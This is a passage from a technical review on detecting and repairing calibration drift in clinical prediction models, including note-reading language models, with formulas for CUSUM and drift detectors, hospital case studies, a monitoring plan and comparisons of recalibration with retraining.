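The duplicate curve gives the share of test notes that closely resemble some training note:

L(τ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[maxₖ s(i, k) ≥ τ]

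Here n is the number of test notes, and s(i, k) is the similarity between test note i and training note k, for example the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because the result depends on the threshold τ, the proposal is to use several thresholds. A similar curve for each year, comparing notes with the same patient's earlier ones, would help in studying drift.

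The worked example shows only the format. Its 498,000 notes are synthetic, and the paper describes its leakage rates as illustrative and its de-identification scores as placeholders. The leakage rates fall from 6.2% at a similarity of 0.3 to 0.2% at 0.85, and the paper presents the same four rates as shares of the training notes in one place and of the test notes in another. The notes use ICD-9 codes even though their admission dates run to 2019, so they don't reflect the change of codes in real US records.

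Bedi and colleagues found that 19.9% of sentences in the private discharge records they used to test CARE nearly repeated an earlier sentence from the same hospital stay. The figure was 16.5% for exact repeats and 23.9% at the loosest threshold. These figures don't measure overlap between training and test notes, but they suggest how much repetition a real corpus can contain.

Under TeMLM, a hospital with a private corpus publishes hashes, summary statistics and the log of steps, and keeps detailed logs and sample notes for authorized auditors. Outsiders could then check whether a test set came from later years, though they would still have to trust the hospital's account. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues acknowledge that adding such logs to an existing system can be expensive.

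### Keeping or dropping old records

Old records make the corpus larger, which matters most for rare outcomes. About 1.9% of the patients in NYU's training records died in hospital, so collecting 200 deaths, the suggested minimum for a calibration curve, takes more than 10,000 discharges. A small hospital that kept only its latest year of records might not have enough. But a model trained on old records also learns old treatments, codes and writing habits.

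Thomas and colleagues found that models pretrained on the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's web pages and biomedical abstracts better than models pretrained on all years, but had no clear advantage on research preprints. They recommend using old text less often in training rather than discarding it. They also fine-tuned a model on a fixed number of labelled reports of software flaws. Taking all of these reports from the latest year raised accuracy on the next year's reports by an average of 2.63 percentage points.

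In the legal experiments, training on old and new documents together worked better than training on the new ones alone. Recent examples are better when the number of examples is fixed, but adding old ones to them can still help. A reasonable compromise for a hospital is to pretrain on old notes, which teach medical language, and take labelled outcomes mainly from recent years, since the outcomes determine the model's probabilities.

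Privacy law can require a hospital to delete its older notes. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, lets organisations keep identifiable data only as long as their purpose requires, with exceptions that include research. If a hospital deletes notes while a model trained on them is still in use, nobody can search them for a template or a leak that might explain the model's drift.

The hospital can prepare for this by running the audit before the deletion and keeping the summary figures. It should also log the deletion, because the files will no longer match their hashes. The hospital can check calibration without the notes, using only the number of patients, their average score and the number who had the outcome for each month and range of scores. These figures reveal far less about patients than the notes do, although figures for very small groups could still identify someone.

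## Tests of monitoring methods

A hospital that keeps its scores and outcomes can check calibration at any time. Monitoring methods provide rules for how often to check and how large an error counts as drift. Some methods compare scores with outcomes, which measures calibration directly but only once the outcomes are known. Others compare new notes or scores with old ones, which can be done sooner but doesn't measure calibration. Most tests of both kinds used conventional clinical models, images or simulated data. The test closest to a domain language model used the text of emergency calls in Valencia, but it measured ranking rather than calibration.

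### A calibration curve that moves with each case

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, built a detector that works case by case. Its first part is a calibration curve that shifts slightly with every new outcome. In its simplest form, this is the regression that defines the calibration intercept and slope:

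logit(c) = α + β · logit(p)

Here p is the model's score and c is the current estimate of the true risk at that score. If α starts at 0 and β at 1, c equals p. When a patient's outcome y arrives (1 or 0), online gradient descent moves both numbers in the direction that would have made the outcome less surprising:

α ← α + η · (y − c)

β ← β + η · (y − c) · logit(p)

With a step size η of 0.01, a patient with a score of 0.35 who returns to the hospital raises the curve at that score from 35% to 35.2%, and one who doesn't return lowers it from 35% to 34.9%. If the true risk is 35%, there are nearly two small steps down for each larger step up, so the curve stays roughly where it is. If the true risk has risen to 45%, the curve rises. Large steps make the curve respond quickly to a real change, but also to chance variation, so the team used a method called Adam, which adjusts the step sizes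 as it goes.

The second part, Adwin (short for adaptive windowing), looks for growth in the gap between the scores and the curve:

1. Add the newest gap to a window of recent ones.
2. Divide the window into an older and a newer part, trying many dividing points.
3. Raise an alarm if the average gap in the newer part is larger by more than chance would explain.
4. After an alarm, drop the older part.

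The detector becomes sensitive to smaller changes over time, because its window of cases keeps growing while nothing changes. The test is one-sided, so it doesn't detect improvements. The cases left in the window after an alarm show how the model performs now, and the hospital can use them to repair it. Davis and colleagues report accurate detection in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, these remaining cases came mostly from after the drift began. Researchers can't confirm this in real records or reliably count false alarms there, because nobody knows exactly when the drift began.

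Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, ran the detector on surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forests on 2013 cases to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, then monitored them over 1,567,321 cases from 2014 to 2023. The alarms led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. These counts don't show which model drifted most, because readmissions were about nine times as common as deaths, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect.

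All three models needed recalibration in 2014, their first year. This may reflect initial error rather than drift. Among held-back patients from 2013, there were only 0.92 observed cases for each one the pneumonia model predicted. If the calibration curve starts at α = 0 and β = 1, it takes time to adjust to an error that was there from the start, so the error appears to grow.

### A cumulative-sum chart

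A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is simpler. It adds up evidence for one particular kind of drift and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapted it to calibration. The user first chooses the drift that matters, as a multiplier δ for the odds and a slope γ. If that drift has happened, the true risk for a score p is

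g(p) = δ · p^γ / (δ · p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

On the log-odds scale, this is the calibration regression again, with an intercept of ln δ and a slope of γ. For each outcome, the chart computes how much more likely that outcome is with the drift than without it, takes the logarithm W, and adds it to a total that can't go below zero:

S_new = max(0, S_old + W)

For a rise of one half in the odds (δ = 1.5, γ = 1), the two scores in the earlier example of a thousand discharges give these values:

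| Score | Risk after the drift | W if the patient returns | W if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.3% | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.35 | 44.7% | +0.24 | −0.16 |

In the first year of that example, when the model was calibrated, the values add up to −7.4, so the total keeps falling back to zero. In the second year they add up to +7.2, and the total climbs.

Franck and colleagues set the limit by simulating thousands of sets of outcomes at each step, assuming the scores are correct, and choosing a value that only a small share of the simulated totals exceed. With a share of 0.005, a false alarm occurs about once in 200 steps. At a hospital with 240 discharges a day, a chart that took one step per discharge would give more than one false alarm a day. A share of 1 in 100,000 would reduce this to one about every 14 months. By a standard approximation, the chart would then detect the second-year drift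 after roughly 800 discharges, or a little over three days.

The team measured the average number of steps to an alarm in simulations, some with one case per step and some with three:

| Drift | One case per step | Three cases per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (chart for higher odds) | 234 | 212 |
| Odds doubled | 37 | 20 |
| Odds halved | 38 | 19 |
| Slope of 2 | 43 | 18 |
| Slope of 0.5 | 28 | 16 |

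These conditions were favourable. The predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a case with a predicted risk near 0.5 gives more information about the odds than one at 0.05. The team also tuned each chart to the same drift that the team then simulated. A chart tuned to rising odds is slow to detect falling ones, so a hospital would need several charts, each with its own false alarms.

In a test on photographs, the team trained a network to tell vehicles from animals but left out all planes and birds. The chart gave no signal during 8,000 pictures of the familiar types, then signalled after 47 pictures of planes and birds. Those 47 pictures came in a row, whereas a new disease would appear in only a small share of a hospital's notes. If it appeared in one note in 50, it would take 2,350 discharges to see 47 cases, and the ordinary cases in between would weaken the signal.

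The test also shows why a model needs calibrating before monitoring begins. Even when the network had seen every type in training, its raw scores had a calibration slope of only 0.17, and a chart of those scores kept rising although nothing had drifted.

Franck and colleagues describe the 2020 detector as usable only with logistic regression, but the veterans' study used it to monitor random forests. Both methods need only scores and outcomes, so either could monitor a language model whose internals the hospital can't see. Hospital researchers have also begun to use statistical process control, the family of methods that includes CUSUM. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) applied it to a model that predicts blood-culture results in emergency departments.

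### How long the outcomes take

Suppose a model predicts an average readmission risk of 11%, and the hospital wants to know if the true rate has risen to 13%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of discharges it needs is

n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.11 and p₁ is 0.13. This gives about 2,000. NYU Langone had about 240 discharges a day during the NYUTron trial, so it would collect them in just over a week. It would then have to wait 30 days to learn whether the last patients came back. By the time it had the answer, on about day 39, it would have scored another 7,200 discharges with the same model.

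A monitor that processes outcomes as soon as they arrive can raise a false alarm. A readmission can appear on day 3, but the hospital can't record "not readmitted" until day 30, so the first outcomes it processes will be mostly readmissions. The hospital should instead enter each discharge into the monitor once its 30 days are over, in order of discharge date.

*Validation is not enough* recommends using partial labels or proxy events for earlier checks. Readmission within 7 days is a possible proxy. If 40% of the 30-day readmissions happen in the first week, the hospital would need to detect a rise from 4.4% to 5.2%. That takes about 5,400 discharges, more than twice as many as for 30-day readmissions, but the result would come after about 30 days instead of 39. The time saving depends on early and late readmissions rising together. A programme of phone calls in the first week, for example,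 could reduce early readmissions but only postpone some of them.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital ran a separate test at the 5% level every week, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. CUSUM limits account for this repetition, unlike a standard significance test.

Some hospitals reuse data from earlier patients to get a large enough sample. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models of 28-day survival for Covid-19 patients in New York City. The researchers checked calibration in a window of 2,000 patients and moved it forward by 500 at a time. If the true rate rises by two percentage points just as the window moves, the change affects only a quarter of the patients in the next window, so the window's average rises by half a point. The average reflects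 the full change after four moves.

Checks on smaller groups take much longer. The table shows the time needed to detect the same rise, from 11% to 13%, within a group:

| Share of discharges | Discharges per day | Time to collect 2,000 | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 240 | 9 days | 39 days |
| 25% | 60 | 34 days | 64 days |
| 5% | 12 | 5.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 1% | 2.4 | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |

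The 7-day proxy would lengthen the wait for the 5% group, since collecting 5,400 discharges would take 15 months. Rare outcomes also lengthen the wait. If hospital deaths rose in the same proportion, from 1.9% to about 2.2%, detecting the change would require about 12,900 discharges, even for the whole hospital.

Even a national system can have little data on some groups. In the veterans' study, about 3,700 cases a quarter involved women, and at the overall death rate of 1%, fewer than 40 of those women would have died. Davis and colleagues found that recalibrating for the whole population sometimes narrowed the differences in performance between groups and sometimes widened them, so a good overall result doesn't replace checks by group. But a hospital that tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect one false alarm per round on average.

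### Detectors that use only notes and scores

Input-based detectors do not have to wait for labels. As Guan and colleagues describe them, they compare a distribution from a reference period with one from a recent window and raise an alarm when the distance between the two exceeds a threshold. The distributions can be of the model's inputs or its outputs.

The population stability index (PSI) works on anything that the hospital can sort into categories, such as score ranges, note lengths or the presence of a phrase:

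PSI = Σₖ (aₖ − eₖ) · ln(aₖ / eₖ)

Here eₖ is the share of notes in category k in the reference period, and aₖ is the share now. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change.

In the earlier "lives alone" example, a new template raised the share of notes with that phrase from 10% to 30%, which gives a PSI of 0.27. The alarm would be useful because a model that relied on the phrase would now overestimate readmissions. One day's notes would be enough to detect the jump. But if a hospital opened a heart-failure unit and the share of heart-failure notes rose from 10% to 30%, the PSI would also be 0.27, even if every prediction were still correct. In the example of a thousand discharges, the PSI of the scores is zero, although the odds of readmission rose by half.

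Two other methods use the whole note. A language model can turn each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content, and a two-sample test can then compare the old embeddings with the new ones. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where k measures how similar two embeddings are:

MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

If old and new notes come from the same distribution, a new note is on average as similar to an old one as two old notes are to each other, so the result is close to zero. The hospital shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recomputes the result each time to see how far from zero it can be by chance.

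The third method trains a classifier to tell old notes from new ones and tests it on notes it hasn't seen. An AUROC near 50% means it found no difference. If the AUROC is higher, staff can look up which words the classifier used. These might come from a new template, or just from the year in the date line, so staff should remove dates before training. With thousands of notes, any of these methods can detect differences that have no effect on the model.

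### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested an input-based detector on the records of 143,049 patients in general medicine wards from 2010 to 2020. The model was a recurrent network that predicted death in hospital within two weeks from 91 features, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports. The team first tried several detectors on artificial changes, such as random noise and swapped features. The best detector applied the MMD test to the network's output probabilities.

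They then tried it on real differences between groups of patients, hospitals and periods:

| Difference | Detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly for younger groups |
| Men and women | No |
| Arrivals from nursing homes or acute-care institutions | Yes |
| Moving a model from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Moving a model from academic to community hospitals | No |
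| Fewer BNP or D-dimer tests (for heart failure and blood clots) at one hospital | Yes |
| A more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| The Covid-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020, in a 14-day window | Yes |

The length of the window mattered in the pandemic results, where the first wave stood out over two weeks but not when the team pooled it with the months that followed. The missed troponin upgrade may reflect the choice of detector. A detector that uses only the model's outputs will not pick up changes that barely affect them. This avoids some alarms about harmless changes, but it also misses changes in practice that the outputs fail to reflect.

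After the fall in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUROC dropped by 12 points for patients with respiratory disease. The fall in BNP testing also came with a 26-point drop for patients with diseases of the nervous system. When the team moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 5 points for patients aged 65 or over. It rose by 7 points for younger patients, but a measure of precision fell sharply for that group.

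The figures for single diseases are less certain than they look. The team checked many patient groups, some of them small, so a few large changes would occur by chance. The margins of error apparently come from training the network five times from different starting points, so they leave out chance differences between patients.

The team also used the alarms to trigger retraining and reports that this raised the AUROC by 44 points during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. Because an AUROC can't exceed 100%, the unchanged model would have had to score 56% or less, barely better than chance. This is hard to believe, because the model scored between 75% and 87% in the disease groups for which the paper gives figures.

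The study doesn't report calibration. The team gave deaths extra weight in training to make up for their rarity, which pushes predicted risks up, so the probabilities would have needed correction from the start. The label delay was only two weeks, no longer than the detector's own window, so a detector that doesn't need labels saves little time for this kind of outcome. It would save more for readmission within 30 days, and far more for loan defaults or court rulings.

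### Emergency calls in Valencia

In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) analysed text directly, using 2,574,230 records of emergency medical calls in the Valencian region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. A language model turned each dispatcher's free-text notes into an embedding. The team reduced each embedding to three numbers, estimated the distribution of these numbers for every month and measured the distance between the monthly distributions.

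The text changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and information storage system. A smaller change followed in March 2020, though the paper does not establish its cause, and another came in July 2021. The notes also varied with the seasons, with warm and cold months forming separate groups. A monitor that compared each month with the one before could therefore flag the arrival of winter as drift. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years would avoid this.

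To see whether these changes mattered, the team trained classifiers to predict from the embeddings whether a call involved an immediate threat to life, and tested each one on calls from every year. The classifier trained only on 2014 calls had the lowest AUROCs. The change of protocol is a likely reason, but that classifier also had the fewest training records, because each later one also used the calls from all earlier years. Training one classifier per year, each on the same number of calls, would separate the two explanations.

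All the classifiers did unusually well on calls from 2020, regardless of which years they were trained on. The team attributes this to lockdown, which removed many routine and traumatic emergencies and made the remaining calls more alike and easier to classify.

The notes on both life-threatening and other calls changed in much the same way as the notes overall, so the two-step correction for prevalence shift would not have been safe to use here.

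Fernández-Narro and colleagues examined eleven years of maps and plots retrospectively. Their software doesn't yet have thresholds for raising an alarm, so it has no detection time or false-alarm rate to compare with those of a CUSUM chart. A person watching the monthly plots in 2014 would have had to decide whether one odd month was the start of a change.

### Input alarms and actual errors

The main objection to input-based monitoring is that input drift may be harmless, while harmful drift may leave the inputs unchanged. These are the results that bear on it:

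| Change | Visible in the inputs or scores? | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer BNP and D-dimer tests, Toronto | Yes | Worse for several patient groups |
| Community model at academic hospitals, Toronto | Yes | Worse for older patients, mixed for younger ones |
| New protocol and storage system, Valencia | Yes | Worse for the classifier trained only on earlier calls |
| Calls in 2020, Valencia | Yes | Better for every classifier |

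In 2020 the text changed and ranking improved, which supports the first half of the objection. A rule that automatically retrained the model after every input alarm would have replaced it when it was ranking calls best. But ranking can improve while calibration worsens, so the classifiers' probabilities could still have been less well calibrated that year.

The second half of the objection follows from the theory of concept shift. Neither study could test how often harmful drift stays invisible, because both started from known events or visible changes in the data and then looked at performance. The *dashi* team did simulate errors in the outcomes, by miscoding many women with normal blood sugar as having gestational diabetes. They found the errors by plotting blood sugar separately for women with and without the diagnosis, which requires the outcomes.

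A fair test would count how many of the errors found through outcomes the input detector had already flagged, and how many alarms it raised while calibration was good. The veterans' records would suit this test because the outcome-based detector has already produced a list of dates. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* examines input shifts as an early indicator in MIMIC-IV, the newer public version of the Boston records. But the dates in MIMIC-IV are too coarse to show whether a warning came weeks or months ahead.

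### A monitoring plan for a model that reads notes

The evidence favours using both kinds of signal for different purposes. Outcomes show whether the probabilities are wrong, and inputs can show within days that something has changed and often what it was. A hospital with about 240 discharges a day could start with this plan:

| Signal | Frequency | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for a fixed set of 100 old notes | Daily | Any change | Software team |
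| Missing, late or truncated notes | Daily | Twice the usual rate | Software team |
| Average score and share of patients flagged | Weekly | Average differs by 1 point from the same weeks last year | Data team |
| Note length, templates, common phrases, share of AI drafts | Monthly | PSI above 0.25 | Data team and records staff |
| CUSUM charts of completed 30-day outcomes | Daily | About one false alarm a year per chart | Data team, then the doctor responsible for the model |
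| Fixed-slope intercept and slope | Monthly | Intercept beyond ±0.2, or slope outside 0.8 to 1.2 | Doctor responsible for the model |
| The same measures by ward, age, sex and ethnicity | Every six months, on all data so far that year | Same, if chance is an unlikely explanation | Patient safety committee |

These thresholds are starting points, and the hospital should first try them on a few years of stored scores to see how many alarms they would have raised.

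The fixed notes show whether the software has changed. Their text stays the same, so any change in score comes from the model or the programs around it. This check matters most for models that a vendor can update. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that difference may come from random sampling, so the hospital should keep the model's settings constant or allow for a small amount of variation.

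The limits on the intercept should depend on the decisions staff make. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that drift can be statistically significant without being clinically important. This hospital has about 7,200 discharges a month, which gives the intercept a standard error of about 0.04, so even a harmless shift of 0.1 would be statistically significant. With a decision threshold of 7%, a patient with a score of 0.05 crosses it when the intercept reaches 0.36. An alarm set at 0.2 would go off before that point, and a shift of that size is well outside the range of chance.

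The pattern of alarms helps staff find the cause. If the phrase counts and the average score jump on the day of a template update, and calibration worsens among those discharges a month later, the template is the likely cause. If calibration worsens but the notes have not changed, staff should look for a change in treatment, in how the hospital records readmissions or in how often nurses act on high scores. An input alarm alone is a reason to investigate and to check the next batch of outcomes early, but it is too soon to change the probabilities.

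Data teams don't need a detector to find planned changes. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* describes a framework that includes preventive and pre-emptive maintenance as well as reactions to problems. For a model that reads notes, one inexpensive preventive step is to require anyone who edits a widely used template, changes a diagnosis code or introduces an AI scribe to tell the data team beforehand. The team can then run the model on sample notes in the old and new formats and compare the scores before the change goes live.

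The doctor responsible for the model needs the authority to suspend it without waiting for the committee to meet. The data team can measure an error in the probabilities, but someone with clinical responsibility has to judge whether patients are safer with the flawed score or with no score.

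## Comparisons of recalibration and retraining

A hospital can correct a model's drifted probabilities (recalibration) or train the model again on newer records (retraining). Recalibration estimates one or two parameters, while retraining a language model can change millions. In most studies of conventional clinical models, recalibration repaired calibration about as well as retraining did and needed far less new outcome data. But it can't fix a model that has become worse at ranking patients. *Learning from drops*, an article on prediction models in cancer research, recommends deciding how much of the model to change based on the kind of error and the amount of new data.

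### Adjusting the probabilities

The smallest repair is an intercept update, which adds the same number a to every patient's log-odds:

logit(p′) = logit(p) + a

The data team chooses the constant *a* so that the average corrected prediction equals the outcome rate among recent patients. The update multiplies every patient's odds by eᵃ, so it is the right correction for prevalence shift. It needs little data because every recent patient helps estimate the same number. With the earlier thousand discharges, *a* has a standard error of about 0.11, so the corrected odds would usually be within 25% of the correct odds. The update fails when low scores and high scores are wrong in different directions.

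Updating the intercept and slope together also makes the predictions more or less extreme:

logit(p′) = α + β · logit(p)

Here α and β come from the joint calibration regression on recent outcomes. The slope is harder to estimate than an offset because it depends on having enough patients at both ends of the range of predicted risk. Among the thousand discharges, its standard error is about 0.09, so a model with a perfect slope could get an estimate of 0.85 by chance and be corrected unnecessarily. The method also fails if the calibration curve isn't close to a straight line on the log-odds scale.

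Temperature scaling is common for neural networks. It divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers, this amounts to

logit(p′) = logit(p) / T

Temperature scaling with a T above 1 makes predictions less extreme, and one value of T works for any number of answer options, so the method suits a chat model that preference training has made overconfident. But for a yes-or-no outcome, a prediction of 50% always stays at 50%, and other predictions stay on the same side of it. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct a model for an outcome that has become more common at every score.

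Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts recent patients by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group had the lower outcome rate. Suppose three groups of 100 patients have scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and their observed rates are 9%, 16% and 14%. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so both groups get a risk of 15%. The method doesn't use log-odds, so it also works on scores of exactly zero, like those from sampling GPT-4o ten times. It is less reliable with small groups because if the 30 patients with the lowest scores all stay well, it gives each of them a risk of zero.

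### One drifted model, several repairs

System A, the intensive-care model followed in live use, ended with a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If these came from a joint fit, the correction is

logit(p′) = −0.36 + 0.71 · logit(p)

A score of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.94. Multiplying by 0.71 gives −2.09, and subtracting 0.36 gives −2.45, which is a probability of 0.08. The same steps change 0.30 to 0.28 and 0.80 to 0.65.

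The effect of the smaller repairs depends on the mix of patients. Suppose that 900 patients have a score of 0.05, 80 have a score of 0.30 and 20 have a score of 0.80. The model predicts 85 transfers to intensive care, but about 107 happen. Fitting each repair to these patients gives the following probabilities:

| Original score | Actual risk | Intercept only | Temperature | Intercept and slope |
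|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The intercept update adds 0.31 to the log-odds because the model predicted too few transfers overall. This corrects the total but increases the errors for the 100 highest-scoring patients. Temperature scaling, with T at about 1.20, moves the top scores in the right direction but not far enough. Isotonic regression would give each group its observed rate, but the top group's rate has a standard error of about 0.11 because the group has only 20 patients.

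Applying the intercept of −0.36 alone would lower a score of 0.05 to 0.035 instead of raising it to 0.08. This would be correct only if the intercept came from a fit with the slope fixed at 1.

A correct repair can also disrupt the staff's work. At a threshold of 0.07, the old model flags 100 of these 1,000 patients and the corrected model flags all of them. The hospital would probably have to raise the threshold until its staff can handle the number of flagged patients, which is a separate decision from correcting the probabilities.

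### Why recalibration can't restore ranking

An intercept update, temperature scaling and a correction with a positive slope all keep patients in the same order. Each applies an increasing function g to the predicted probabilities, so g(pᵢ) > g(pⱼ) exactly when pᵢ > pⱼ. The AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, but it never ranks a lower-scoring patient above a higher-scoring one.

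System A's AUROC fell from 82% to 78%, and it would stay at 78% after any of these recalibration methods. Recalibration uses only the model's score. Suppose that 200 patients have a score of 0.20, and that 100 of them take a new drug that lowers their risk to 0.10 while the others have a risk of 0.30. Recalibration must assign all 200 the same risk, but a retrained model could learn what the drug's name means and separate the two groups.

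A negative slope is the exception because it reverses the order. In the earlier example of a market where good and bad news swap places, a slope of −1 would restore the AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70. A clinical model is unlikely to go wrong in this way.

### Training the model again

New fine-tuning trains either the pretrained network or the model in use on recent notes with known outcomes. The model can then learn that a phrase has changed its meaning or that a treatment has lowered a particular group's risk. Fine-tuning can also go wrong in many more ways than recalibration, since NYUTron has 109 million parameters. With few outcomes, the new model can fit chance patterns and become overconfident. It will also learn the effect of any care that the old scores triggered, as in the home-visit example.

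Continued pretraining is a larger step, in which the developers resume training the network to predict words, using recent notes without outcome labels. The network can learn new words and templates this way, but not that the risks have changed. In a model built like NYUTron, continued pretraining also changes the 768 numbers that represent each note. Because the classification layer was fitted to the old numbers, the developers have to fine-tune the model again and then check its calibration from the beginning.

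### Choosing the smallest sufficient repair

A larger update always fits the data used to make it at least as well as a smaller one, so a good fit to those data is no reason to prefer it. Vergouwe (2017) proposes a sequence of statistical tests that allows a larger update only when a smaller one fits significantly worse. In an example with a prostate cancer model, a single test selected a revision of the whole model, but the revised model was overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.86. The sequence of tests selected an intercept update, which did not overfit.

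Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, extend the idea to models such as random forests and neural networks. In outline, their procedure works like this:

1. Draw patients at random from the new data and fit each candidate repair to them. The candidates range from no change to a full refit.
2. Score each repair on patients left out of the draw, using a measure such as the Brier score.
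3. Repeat this many times to see how much the scores vary by chance.
4. Choose the simplest repair that does about as well as the best one.

The team simulated several kinds of shift to see what the procedure would choose:

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update or modest recalibration |
| Outcome rate | Intercept update |
| Link between predictors and outcome | Full refit |

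These choices agree with the theory of dataset shift, and they calibrated the model about as well as more complex updates did, or better. On real admissions to veterans' hospitals, when there were few new patients, the procedure sometimes selected an update that later results showed was too simple.

In a follow-up study, *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) compared three policies: never updating, refitting the whole model every year, and following the procedure. Following the procedure mostly meant occasional recalibration, and it produced better-calibrated predictions than either fixed policy. They also found that regression models, random forests and neural networks needed updates of different sizes at different times, which is evidence against using a single schedule for all of a hospital's models.

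A later study by the same group applied the procedure, together with monitoring, to a model that predicts kidney injury after heart catheterization. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the model needed one retraining and two recalibrations in six years. It was better calibrated than both the original model and one that the team retrained every year. The group's three favourable results are encouraging, but all concern models with fixed lists of predictors.

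### The number of new outcomes

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 clinical studies that tried to repair drift. Calibration had worsened over time in all 11 studies that evaluated it, whereas ranking had worsened in only 3 of 12. In general, every type of repair preserved calibration, but not all preserved ranking. Refitting often improved calibration no more than recalibration did.

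The three studies that found a loss of ranking all used records from Beth Israel hospital in Boston, and two of them covered its change of record system. Recalibration would not have helped there, because the models had lost their inputs. The agreement on calibration among the review's studies is also fairly narrow, since 13 of the 15 used logistic regression and only two used neural networks. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a repair that failed.

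The studies in the review used different amounts of new data, so it is hard to say how much each repair needs. Ma, Jia and Zhang tested this directly in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026). They built a regression model on 14 answers from a 2015 survey of US school students to identify those who had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They applied the unchanged model to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 85.2% and 86.0% and its calibration slope stayed near 1, but it overestimated risk in every year except 2021.

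For each later survey, the team repaired the model with between 250 and 4,000 new responses and tested it on other students, repeating this 50 times. They counted a repair as successful if the intercept ended within 0.10 of zero and the slope between 0.90 and 1.10. These are the success rates with 1,000 responses:

| Survey | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
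| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

A full refit on 250 responses, of which only about 19 to 27 reported an attempt, lowered the median AUROC by about 4 points. The intercept update beat the full refit in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 2,000 responses, the intercept update succeeded at least 92% of the time.

In the 2021 results, the original model already met the team's calibration standard, so the intercept update was unnecessary. In 16% of repetitions, the update moved the model outside that standard. Updating on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model has drifted, would carry this risk every time.

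An intercept update can work even when drift has mixed causes. Between 2015 and 2023, changes in students' answers should have raised the rate of reported attempts by 1.9 percentage points. But students who gave the same answers became less likely to report an attempt, which lowered the rate by 1.0 points. Updating the intercept alone was enough to correct the net error.

The conditions favoured the intercept update because the slope had hardly moved. That update would have done much worse on a model like System A. The model also identified past attempts from answers in the same survey instead of predicting future ones. The survey gives students different weights, so 1,000 responses carried about as much information as 383 to 639 equally weighted ones. A hospital might need fewer cases for the same precision if its outcome is as common as the survey's.

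### Lung transplants

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, simulated repeated updates to a US model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The official score that helps allocate donor lungs had been updated only twice since 2005. The team built their model on transplants from 2007 to 2009, when 17.8% of patients died within a year, and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, when the figure was 13.2%. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths.

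| Quarterly update | AUROC and slope, latest quarter's data | AUROC and slope, latest eight quarters' data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3%, 0.79 | 60.3%, 0.79 |
| Intercept | 60.5%, 0.76 | 60.8%, 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 60.1%, 0.77 | 60.7%, 0.92 |
| Vergouwe's tests | 57.5%, 0.12 | 60.0%, 0.64 |
| Full refit | 57.0%, 0.02 | 60.2%, 0.76 |

The refit estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths, and its predictions became so extreme that the slope was almost zero. With eight quarters of data it did nearly as well as recalibration but never better. Updating the slope also helped only when there was more than one quarter of data. (Recalibration changed the AUROC slightly because the figure pools patients from all quarters, and each quarter had its own correction.)

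Vergouwe's tests didn't prevent overfitting in the smallest samples. When they were applied to one quarter of the data, five of the 12 resulting updates were full refits. This suggests that a procedure for choosing repairs also needs a rule that excludes larger repairs when there are few outcomes.

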